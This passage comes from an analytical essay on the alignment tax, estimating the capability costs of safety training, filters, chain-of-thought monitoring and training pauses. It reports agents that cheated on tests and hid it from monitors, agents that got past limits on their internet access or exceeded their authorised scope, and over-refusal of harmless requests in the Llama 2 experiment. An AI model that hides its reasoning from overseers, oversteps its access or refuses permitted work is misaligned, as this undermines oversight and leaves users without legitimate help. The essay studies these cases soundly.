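The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different parts of the curve. The table uses the same rough positions as the baseline section, with the raw model at x = 0, the instruction-tuned model at 2, the helpful-only model at 4 and the finished product at 6.

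| Comparison | Units covered | Preference or reward | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, instruction tuning | 0 to 2 | Rises | Mixed |
| Ouyang and colleagues, RLHF with pretraining data | 2 to 4 | Rises further | Mixed, mostly close to GPT-3 |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | 0 to 6 | Rises | Small models fall, large ones rise or stay level |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 0 to 6 | Raw model not compared | Exam average level |
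| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | 2 to 6 | Rises | Reading and translation fall, common sense rises and then falls |

These positions show only the order of the stages. Nobody has measured the work in these studies in a common unit, so the distance from 2 to 4 at OpenAI may not equal the distance from 2 to 4 anywhere else. InstructGPT belongs near 4 because its makers put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and it usually complied with harmful requests. When one prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, it suggested using unwatched corners and switching bar codes.

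The curve for people's preferences clearly rises over the first four units. The curve for large models' test scores seems nearly flat, with dips that depend on the test, the prompt and the care taken in training. An index that gave preferences enough weight would rise and then level off or fall, as 8x − x² does, while one based only on test scores would show almost no early gain.

Bai and colleagues started from raw models and found a bonus at 13 billion parameters and above. The OpenLLaMA-3B study used the same kind of feedback but started from a tuned model with 3 billion parameters, and it found a tax. Either the starting point or the model size could explain the different results. To separate the two, someone would have to instruction-tune a small and a large model and then apply the same RLHF to both.

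The GPT-4 result gives the total effect of all six units but doesn't determine the slope. The change of 0.3 points could mean that no unit had any effect on exams, or that early gains and later losses cancelled out.

None of these comparisons subtracts the opportunity cost. For InstructGPT, that cost was too small to reverse the preference result, but subtracting it could turn an unchanged test score into a small loss.

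### Do these gains amount to a negative tax?

People who believe in a negative alignment tax point out that the leading laboratories all adopted RLHF, most likely because they couldn't have competed without it. They see RLHF as an early and imperfect example of the kind of technique safety researchers should look for, one so useful that even a developer with no interest in safety has to use it.

Some critics reply that instruction tuning is product work. A company selling a chatbot has to make it answer questions, whatever the company thinks about safety. The evidence from InstructGPT supports them, since its training prompts came largely from customers and its developers prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness when the two conflicted. As with the attribution rules discussed earlier, accepting this argument lowers the average return but leaves the current slope unchanged. The argument therefore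 matters much more for deciding whether to credit safety research with the success of chatbots than for estimating the return on the next safeguard.

A stricter version of this reply is that the word "tax" should cover only methods that leave the developer worse off. If nine methods in ten improve a product, the tax is the loss from the tenth. This usage is reasonable, but it makes a negative tax impossible by definition. A race model must also include the gains, because they determine how much safety work a selfish developer does.

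Another reply is that early training reveals ability the model already had. The evidence for this is strong. GPT-4's exam average hardly changed after RLHF. In Bai and colleagues' study, large models gained from RLHF only when the prompt contained no worked examples, and a good prompt did as well as RLHF at programming. GPT-3 could also explain code and follow instructions in French, as InstructGPT did, but it needed more careful prompting.

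InstructGPT's win rates, 85 percent against raw GPT-3 and 71 percent against well-prompted GPT-3, allow a rough estimate of how much was already there. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, they correspond to leads of about 300 and 155 points. If such leads add up, as the scale assumes, the prompt alone delivered about half of the improvement. The other half still needed training, at least with the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues tried. (Two of the researchers had held a competition to find the best one.)

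How much this lowers the estimate depends on who uses the model. Most customers will not spend an hour finding the right prompt, so ability that depends on one is worth little to them, and in a race for customers the whole 300 points count. A laboratory's own researchers can prompt a raw model skilfully, so in a race to automate research the well-prompted raw model is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the early gain is smaller, and on some tests it disappears.

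The most damaging reply is that helpfulness isn't safety. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how researchers trained purely helpful models with RLHF, using only comparisons about helpfulness, before making them harmless. Models they trained on comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness were significantly more harmless. So developers can have the useful part of RLHF without the safe part, which answers the disputed question of whether the two can be separated. Bai and colleagues found that purely helpful models were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Helpfulness training may even increase some dangers. With no special instruction, the largest InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on an automatic measure of toxicity, 0.234 against 0.231. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, it scored 0.400 against 0.285, because it followed instructions better.

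If we accept this reply, safety work starts from the helpful-only model, so nearly all the gains in this section belong to capability work. The limited evidence here about harmlessness training alone suggests that it reduces performance. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models with ten times as much weight on harmlessness as on helpfulness, instead of equal weight, accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell by 7.4 percent for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent for one with 52 billion. These losses are in the reward model, not the finished assistant, though again the larger model lost less.

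The reply is too strong if it excludes every early safety gain, because training for helpfulness also included honesty. Bai and colleagues told people that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose answers that were both helpful and honest. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Users want accurate summaries, and so does anyone worried about AI systems that mislead people. For this part of the work, a developer could hardly have improved the product without also improving safety.

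Some critics object that RLHF makes models avoid only the bad behaviour that people can recognise, and so hides deeper failures. This objection concerns k, the amount by which a unit of safety work lowers the chance of disaster, not C(x). If k is close to zero, the early units may still have raised capability, but an analyst would be wrong to count them as safety effort in a model of catastrophic risk.

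For a race model about catastrophe, the best starting point is probably the helpful-only model, with honesty training counted separately where a developer can identify it. The largest measured gains came from teaching models to do what users ask, which developers would have done anyway to compete. Some work does improve both safety and the product, as the negative-tax argument holds.

### Newer models

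*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) compares 17 models on 222 questions of literary and linguistic analysis. Two of them, DeepSeek V3 Base and Ministral 3 14B Base, are raw models of a more recent generation. They came last whether people or AI models did the marking. Human markers gave them 2.7 and 2.5 percent of the available points, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 7.9 and 7.5 percent. Further training made both families far better at the task.

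The raw models scored badly mainly because their answers seldom contained the analysis the questions required, which fits the older evidence. But the raw and trained models also had different prompts and answer length limits, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of training. The benchmark also doesn't separate the effect of safety training from that of other training.

Separating them has become harder since 2022. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics, programming and long tasks with software, which is capability work by any definition. If we compared a raw frontier model with the finished product, we would attribute all the gains from this work to x. To isolate the safety part, a developer would have to test a well-prompted raw model, a helpful-only model and the finished product on the same tasks with the same harness, and report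 how much effort went into each step.

Without such a comparison, GPT-4's flat exam average is a weak guide to a model like GPT-6 Astra. The bonus that Bai and colleagues found grew with model size up to 52 billion parameters, but beyond that it might have kept growing, levelled off or vanished once raw models became good enough to answer without help. An analyst modelling a race in 2026 can reasonably assume that a raw model gains a great deal from its first instruction tuning, but should use wide ranges for the size of that gain and the share of it due to safety work.

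## Measuring later units: refusals, filters, monitoring and delay

Many people who accept that instruction tuning and RLHF benefited developers on net think most later safety work only reduces a developer's capability or takes up time. This claim is stronger than saying that C(x) = 8x − x² has a negative slope at x = 6, because the slope is also negative when a unit of safety work gives something back but takes away more.

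### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which helps them with mathematics and science. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures what such a model loses when safety training comes last. The main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter chat model that other researchers had trained on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning.

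| Stage | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than reasoning training had added, and SafeChain lowered it by 7.1 points. Both drops are measured from the reasoning model, a suitable baseline for a developer deciding whether to add safety training to a finished reasoning model. Compared with the original chat model, the SafeChain version scores about 16 points higher on reasoning but gives nearly twice as many harmful answers. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, also defines the safety tax as the drop from the reasoning model. It counts any improvement as zero tax, so its measure cannot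 show a gain from safety training.

The safety training took between 10 and 15 minutes on eight processors, so almost none of the loss was opportunity cost. The training itself made the model worse at reasoning.

SafeChain reduced harmful answers by about 30 points and accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers by another 30 points and accuracy by a further 24. Because these are different methods rather than different amounts of the same one, the comparison doesn't establish that later units of safety work reduce accuracy more.

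The results also varied between models. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point on GPQA, the science test, after SafeChain training, though its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Another model, LIMO32B, came closest to a pure loss, dropping 8 points on the same test while its harmful answers rose by 1 point.

The 31-point loss is probably a poor estimate of what a competent developer would lose. Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as simplified, and they trained only on safety examples, with no reasoning examples to preserve the model's reasoning ability. DeepSeek says the last stage of R1's training improved harmlessness and refined reasoning together. SafeChain had also reported gains on some reasoning tests, but Huang and colleagues did not reproduce them.

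Nobody has settled which feature of safety training reduces accuracy. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off, but Huang and colleagues' short examples reduced accuracy the most. The paper also describes a method that freezes, during safety training, the parameters most important for reasoning.

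### Methods that lose about one percent

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,000 examples of safe responses to malicious requests. They either updated all the weights or froze them and trained a small add-on, a technique called LoRA. They argue that the add-on changes the model in directions that its other skills hardly use.

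| Model and test | Before | All weights changed | Add-on only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics (MATH-500) | 71.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama, knowledge (MMLU) | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral, knowledge (MMLU) | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |

With the add-on, Qwen and Llama lost less than 2 percent of their original score on every general test. Mistral lost 5 to 6 percent on two tests. Safety improved nearly as much as with full training for Llama, and somewhat less for the other two. The collapse in MMLU scores under full training is probably weak evidence of lost knowledge, because Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless requests.

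Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, got similar results with reinforcement learning that limits safety updates to changes with little effect on general tasks. They report that most losses on seven general tests were within 1 percent and that the largest was 2.67 percent, but in their results table Llama's score for following instructions fell slightly more, from 96.2 to 93.2. Llama and Qwen both improved slightly at school mathematics, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test fell from 7.5 to 0.2 percent for Llama and from 13.8 to 0.5 percent for Qwen.

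Niu and colleagues also found almost no difference between training on 40 percent of their safety data and training on all of it. The other 60 percent would have been a pure tax, since the developer would have paid for data and compute that had almost no effect on safety or capability.

These losses are much smaller than those Huang and colleagues found, partly because the chat models in the two later studies already had safety training from their developers. The later studies therefore measured the loss from an extra round of training, while Huang and colleagues started from a model that gave harmful answers to 60 percent of harmful questions. The models and methods differ too, and neither of the later studies tested a long-reasoning model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that some loss remains even with the methods that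 reduce it. But the survey defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out the opposite result by definition.

Mou and colleagues also ran the training in three rounds, adding a new group of attack types each time. This comes closer to measuring a slope than a single before-and-after test does.

| Model, method and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
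|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights, MMLU | 54.5 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 44.7 |
| Llama, add-on, MMLU | 54.5 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen, add-on, conversation (out of 10) | 7.65 | 7.90 | 7.65 | 7.63 |

In the first row, the average loss is 3.3 points per round, but the loss in the third round was 8.2. A developer who used the average to decide whether to run the third round would have expected only about 40% of the actual loss. Qwen's conversation score rose in the first round and then fell back to where it began. The rounds contained different attacks, so they are only roughly equal units. The two Llama rows differ in training objective as well as in which weights changed.

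### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate system that checks a user's requests and the model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the answers it lets through are as good as before. Its main drawbacks are the compute it uses and the harmless requests and answers it blocks.

Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, mainly target requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to answer requests. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

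Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute the filter needs. In their final design, a probe that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier. They report each system's compute relative to the first-generation filter. The third column below converts this to a share of the model's own compute, assuming that the first-generation filter still used 23.7 percent.

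| System | Compute relative to first filter | Approximate addition to the model's compute | Refused queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 36% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1 percent to the model's compute, which agrees with the conversion. The 3.5 percent is not measured relative to the model. The system that used the least compute also held up best in Anthropic's tests, so the saving did not come from weaker protection.

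The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073 percent for their first-generation system, which would make the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage one. The 0.05 percent is the share of all queries that the filter flagged during a month of live traffic, so the share of harmless queries it flagged could be lower.

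Gan's model laboratory uses 45 percent of its compute for customers and 50 percent for capability research. Taking the first filter's extra compute from research would slow that research by about 11 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent for the new filter. An analyst who applied the 2025 figure to a laboratory with the 2026 filter would therefore greatly overstate the filter's recurring use of compute.

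Much of the apparent drop in the filter's price reflects a switch from compute to the skilled labour needed to develop it. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system alone. Most of this labour is a one-time cost, which only a large developer can spread over billions of requests.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A developer can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, such as a plan to cheat on a programming task by fooling the tests. The developer can also penalise such plans during training. In *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a little of this pressure made agents more capable and more aligned, but that with too much, the agents still cheated and stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

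The researchers suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not applying strong pressure to the chain of thought. They would give up whatever capability or good behaviour the extra training would have produced. A test of the same model with and without a monitor would miss this loss, because the right comparison is with a model that the developer chose not to train. The finding also complicates the claim that later units are pure tax. The first units of this training improved both safety and capability, but further units may make the model less safe by hiding what the monitor needs to see.

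Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe another way to trade compute for readable reasoning. A developer can replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and is easier to monitor, because longer chains of thought generally reveal more, but it uses more compute overall. As an invented example, if the smaller model uses a third as much compute per word and writes five times as many words, each answer takes about 1.67 times as much compute, a tax of 67 percent. The size of the tax depends on the pair of models a developer can choose from.

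OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents the same research as a way to track how monitorability changes as developers scale up training. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability on the training runs that Guan and colleagues examined. If that continues, developers could keep reasoning readable by doing little more than running the monitors and not training against them. A competitor who found that training directly on the reasoning raised capability would be much more tempted to do so.

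### One model with two sets of safeguards

In 2026 Anthropic began releasing the same model with different safeguards. Its June system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for a restricted group of cyber defenders and lifted the safeguards for them in certain areas. The safeguards are separate from the model's weights, and Anthropic applies them when someone uses the model.

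This makes the pair unusually useful for estimating a slope. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Mythos 5 also had alignment training, so the two products share most of their safety work, and the difference between them is the effect of the last layer.

The loss of value from the last layer is concentrated in a few subjects. Fable 5's filters flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and admits that they sometimes catch harmless requests. Even if every triggered session were legitimate and lost all its value, the average loss would be below 5 percent. The loss could be far higher for a security company working all day in a flagged field.

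An ordinary benchmark would capture little of this tax, since the two products should do equally well on questions that no filter flags. A better test would give both products the same legitimate tasks in the flagged fields, using the same harness. If Mythos completed 90 percent of a set of defensive security tasks and Fable completed 60 percent, the tax on such tasks would be 30 percentage points. If such tasks made up 2 percent of customers' work, the tax on all work would be 0.6 points. Sales and user ratings would be poor substitutes for this test, because the two products have different customers.

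The filter against distillation needs separate treatment because, besides any safety benefit, it makes the model harder for rivals to copy, which a company might want for purely commercial reasons. In a race model, the filter could improve the developer's position even though it sometimes inconveniences a customer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same arrangement for a newer model. Researchers with access could repeat the test on this newer pair to see whether the tax had changed. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 would not show this, because the model had also improved.

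GPT-6 Astra allows a similar comparison in cybersecurity. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes plans to offer less restrictive cyber safeguards than the public version has, through a programme called Daybreak. If the underlying model is the same at both levels of access, the difference in performance on legitimate security work would measure how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance on that work.

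### Pauses and a shelved release

Time can be the largest sacrifice a developer makes for safety, and two leading developers paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises.

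A longer interruption began in September. After an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

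A two-week stop would lengthen an 18-month development period, the length in Gan's example, by about 2.6 percent. The August pause would have added at most that much, because it covered only one kind of training and OpenAI's other work could continue. The September pause was broader and had no announced end, so nobody could quantify the delay at the time.

In a race, lost time matters only relative to rivals. If two developers each lose three weeks, neither gains on the other, though both may lose ground to a third. Counting each developer's pause as a separate loss of capability would overstate the effect on who wins.

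It is also unclear which safety work these pauses should count against. A developer that invests too little in containment may have an incident and then have to stop, so the delay is partly a result of earlier neglect. Suppose a safeguard takes two days of work a year and lowers the yearly chance of a two-week pause by 20 percentage points. It prevents 2.8 days of delay a year on average, so it saves more time than it takes even without counting any other benefit, but no benchmark would measure this return.

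GPT-6.1 Astra raises a similar problem. OpenAI lost whatever the model would have earned from October, but customers also have reason to avoid a model that goes beyond its instructions, so part of what looks like a safety cost came from the product being unfinished.

### How much of this is pure tax?

Some later safety work reduces capability very little. *Alignment Pretraining*, mentioned earlier, added synthetic text to the training mix and tested its effect on capability. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In one version, about 1 percent of the text described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the ordinary model chose the misaligned one 45 percent of the time and the treated model 9 percent. After the same later training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and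 harmless behaviour, the rates were 34 and 9 percent.

The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47, depending on when the researchers added the text.

| Model after later training | Average | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 | 35 |
| Text added throughout | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 | 30 |
| Text added in the last tenth | 47 | 47 | 83 | 58 | 37 |
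| Text added at the very end | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 | 36 |

*Alignment Pretraining* calls this a minimal safety tax, which seems generous for the version with added text throughout training, because it lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests, ARC Easy and PIQA. The late versions used about a tenth as much added text and lost less on those tests, but lost 6 points on MMLU. Each training run took around 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. The experiment is good evidence that a large change in measured behaviour can come with a loss of a few points, but weak evidence that the loss is zero, and it gives no reason to think this work raises capability.

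Developers can also reserve expensive safeguards for the few tasks that need them. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of a task by m and applies to a share f of tasks, total cost rises by a fraction f(m − 1). Making one task in a thousand 100 times as expensive adds about 10 percent to the total. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage filter uses the same idea. The first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and runs on all traffic, while the second runs on 10 percent of it. Together they cost about 43 percent as much as running the second on all traffic.

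The developer must be able to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, or the saving shrinks quickly. Applying the 100-fold safeguard to 5 percent of tasks would make the whole system almost six times as expensive. In a race to build more powerful AI, the dangerous tasks may also be the ones that decide the race, such as designing and training the next model. Delaying those tasks could hold up the whole project even if they use a tiny share of the compute. Concentrating the safeguard on dangerous tasks reduces the tax without turning it into a gain, and it therefore helps most in a race for customers, where most requests are routine.

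The strongest argument that later safety work has a return is that a developer may be unable to sell a model without it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that Anthropic struggled to find a way to release a model of this class and that Fable, with its added safeguards, was the solution. Knowledge Hub Media cites a CNBC report that the broad release was possible only because of the safeguards. Fable can at best equal Mythos on a test of capability, but Anthropic could sell Fable to the public and not Mythos.

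The return from being allowed to release a model comes from reaching a threshold, so it does not belong to the last unit of safety work alone. Suppose a developer's model has a performance of 100 + 8x − x² points after x units of safety work, and the developer may release it only if x is at least 6. At five units, the model has 115 points, but the developer cannot release it. The sixth unit lowers performance to 112 points and allows the developer to sell the model. Crediting that unit with all 112 points would be wrong, because skipping any of the first five would also have left the developer below the threshold. The seventh unit lowers performance by another 5 points and brings no further permission.

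If the developer doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies, one more unit can have a return by raising the chance of approval. Suppose the model has an 80 percent chance of approval at six units, so the developer can expect to sell 0.8 × 112, or about 90 points. The seventh unit lowers performance to 107, so it is worth doing if it raises the chance of approval to at least 84 percent. When a regulator or the company's own safety board judges each release by standards that nobody can predict exactly, it may be reasonable to give up 5 points of capability for a better chance of approval.

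An unreleased model still has value if the developer can use it internally. If the developer can get half of the model's value without releasing it, the seventh unit is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of approval above 88 percent. The argument from release is therefore weaker in a race to automate AI research than in a race for customers. It is weaker still if the risk comes from the developer's own use of the model, since a rule about public release would not prevent that use.

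The return to safety work also depends heavily on who sets the threshold. If a law applies the same standard to everyone, the developer who meets it first can sell first, so safety work becomes part of the competition. A company that sets its own standard can lower it when a rival pulls ahead, which removes the return to meeting the original standard when the pressure to cut safety work is greatest.

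## Estimating the slope instead of the average

To find out what the next unit of safety work does to capability, a researcher has to change the amount of one safety measure and leave everything else alone. Most studies of the safety tax compare a single treated model with an untreated one, which gives only a total or an average. A dose experiment trains several versions of a model with different amounts of the same measure. It has five steps:

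1. Choose one safety measure and at least four doses of it, including the dose in use now and, if possible, a higher one.
2. Start every version from the same model and keep the rest of the training the same, including any training that follows the safety step.
3. Train each dose more than once, and test both the safety and the capability of every version.
4. Fit a curve that can change direction, such as a quadratic.
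5. Report the slope at the current dose together with its uncertainty.

A quadratic can pass exactly through any three points, so at least four doses are needed to check whether it is the right shape.

Results from a small Brazilian-Portuguese model show why the rest of the recipe has to stay the same. According to *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), an early version with 10.6 percent general data in its safety training had an over-refusal rate of 50 percent, meaning that it refused half of the harmless requests in a test. In a later experiment that varied only the share of general data, a model with 10 percent refused 32.4 percent. The early version had also used different examples of helpful answers, so the two results don't belong on one curve. In the later experiment, over-refusal fell to 5.9 percent when general data made up half of the mix, then rose to 11.8 percent at a share of 60 percent.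 (These figures match 11, 2 and 4 refusals out of 34 requests, so the final rise may amount to two requests.)

Later training can also weaken the effect of safety work. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to explain why a harmful request was harmful. On a safety test, 10.5 percent of its answers were harmful immediately afterwards, and 70.1 percent were harmful after further fine-tuning. A researcher who tested the model only before the further fine-tuning would have greatly overstated the safety work's effect on the finished product.

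### Two dose experiments

In an early experiment for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of about 100,000 safety examples. Reward models scored each version for safety and helpfulness. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose considerably and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

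The models with more safety data refused more harmless requests, but such failures barely affect a helpfulness average over thousands of ordinary requests. Taken alone, that average suggests a slope of about zero at every dose. Even at the full dose, the models wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of the ordinary helpfulness prompts. They refused a far larger share of 210 borderline prompts, which sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. In one example, the researchers told the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The versions with up to half of the safety data accepted. The version with all of it declined, calling it inappropriate to discuss such opinions in a professional setting, and its helpfulness score was 0.04, compared with 0.81 at half the dose.

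The experiment also leaves out opportunity cost, because Meta's researchers added safety data without removing any helpfulness data. The model trained on all the safety data therefore had about a ninth more training data than the model trained on none. The researchers suspected that helpfulness stayed level because they already had plenty of helpfulness data. If so, adding more helpfulness data instead would have gained little, and the slope net of opportunity cost would also be close to zero.

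Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, ran a newer experiment in which adding safety examples does reduce ordinary training. They trained two chat models with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, always with the same number of training steps. At each step, they drew the training example from a safety set with probability ρ, the safety weight, and from ordinary medical data otherwise. The table gives their results for five values of ρ.

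| Safety weight ρ | Llama, medical score | Qwen, medical score | Llama, safe answers | Qwen, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.94 | 33.46 | 37.98% | 69.74% |
| 0.25 | 20.51 | 33.89 | 42.71% | 71.89% |
| 0.5 | 21.28 | 34.20 | 55.58% | 78.54% |
| 0.75 | 20.10 | 33.19 | 64.16% | 82.62% |
| 1 | 19.80 | 33.02 | 74.68% | 86.27% |

Both medical scores rise until half of the training examples come from the safety set (a weight of 0.5) and then fall, while safety keeps improving. At a weight of 0.75, Llama's score is still 0.16 points higher than with no safety data, so the average return is positive. But the step from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the score by 1.18 points. A developer who had tested only the weights 0 and 0.75 would have had no reason to reduce the weight to 0.5.

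Fitting a quadratic to Llama's five medical scores gives a slope at 0.75 of about −0.6 points for each further 0.25 of safety weight. With so few scores, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about −1.8 to +0.6. The same calculation for Qwen gives −0.5, with an interval from about −1.5 to +0.4. Neither model's results alone rule out a slope of zero. The similar pattern in both makes chance a less likely explanation, though Shi and colleagues used the same data for both models and trained with a single random seed.

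The quadratic may also be the wrong shape. It gets steeper after its peak, but both models lost most of their score between 0.5 and 0.75 and little from 0.75 to 1. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with more weights between 0.5 and 1 to find out whether the slope flattens.

Part of the early gain may come from training on better answers rather than from safety as such. The ordinary data consisted of unscreened replies from an online health service. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the whole collection, and it classed only about 28 percent of the replies as relatively safe. It then rewrote many of them for the safety set, with instructions to keep them accurate and useful, and clinicians reviewed 25,000. The number of training steps also leaves out the clinicians' work, which was the same at every weight above zero.

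Mou and colleagues kept the safety data at 4,000 examples and varied the general data from 4,000 to 20,000. When they trained all of a model's weights, more general data protected its other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. This is useful for choosing a data mix, but it doesn't give the slope for safety effort, because the amount of safety data never changed and the total training data tripled.

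### Why averages are easier to measure

Suppose every measured score has a standard error of 1 point, which is the typical size of its random error. The difference between two scores has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points. To get a return per unit, a researcher divides both the difference and its error by the number of units between the two doses. The table applies this calculation to the curve C(x) = 8x − x², whose slope at x = 6 is −4.

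| Doses compared | Return per unit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | +2 | 0.24 |
| 3 and 6 | −1 | 0.47 |
| 5 and 6 | −3 | 1.41 |
| 5 and 7 | −4 | 0.71 |
| 4 and 8 | −4 | 0.35 |

Comparing 0 units with 6 gives the most precise estimate, but also the one furthest from the slope. Most studies make this comparison because it needs only a finished model and an untreated one. To measure the effect of the sixth unit alone with an error of 0.24, a researcher would have to repeat each measurement 36 times.

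Testing a dose on each side of the current one works much better. On a quadratic curve, the slope between two doses equally far from x = 6 is exactly the slope at 6, so the researcher can space them widely to reduce the error without adding bias. Having doses on both sides also helps when fitting a curve to four doses. The slope at 6 has a standard error of 0.78 with doses of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and 0.34 with doses of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A developer can train and test a version with more safety work than its product has, without releasing that version.

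The standard error has to include differences between training runs. A benchmark with thousands of questions can measure one model precisely, but retraining that model with another random seed might change its score by more than the safeguard does. Asking every version the same questions helps when comparing them, because an unusually hard set then lowers all the scores.

Economists have a similar problem with investment. A firm's investment should depend on marginal q, the value of one more unit of capital divided by its cost, but outsiders usually observe only average q, or Tobin's q, which is the market value of all the firm's existing capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Fumio Hayashi proved in *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q* (1982) that the two are equal if the firm can't influence prices and has constant returns to scale, both in production and in installing new capital.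 If the firm has market power, average q is higher than marginal q, because it includes monopoly profits that another unit of capital would not add.

The average and marginal returns to safety work are equal at every dose only if C(x) is a straight line through zero. If C(x) is proportional to a power of x, such as the square root, the marginal return is a fixed fraction of the average, so an analyst could convert one into the other. But such a curve can't rise and then fall. If C(x) = 8x − x², which does, the marginal return is two thirds of the average at x = 2, zero at x = 4 and minus twice the average at x = 6, so no conversion factor can replace a dose experiment.

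### A geometric model of the trade-off

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) derives a trade-off curve from the way language models may represent concepts. Some evidence suggests that a model stores concepts, including the readiness to refuse a request, as directions in a high-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety and capability are two such directions, separated by an angle α. Training moves the model's internal state through this space. The safety gain, ΔS, is the distance it moves in the safety direction, and the change in capability, ΔC, is the distance in the capability direction. The total movement is at most B, because developers usually penalise training that takes a model too far from where it started.

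The largest safety gain available for each change in capability is then

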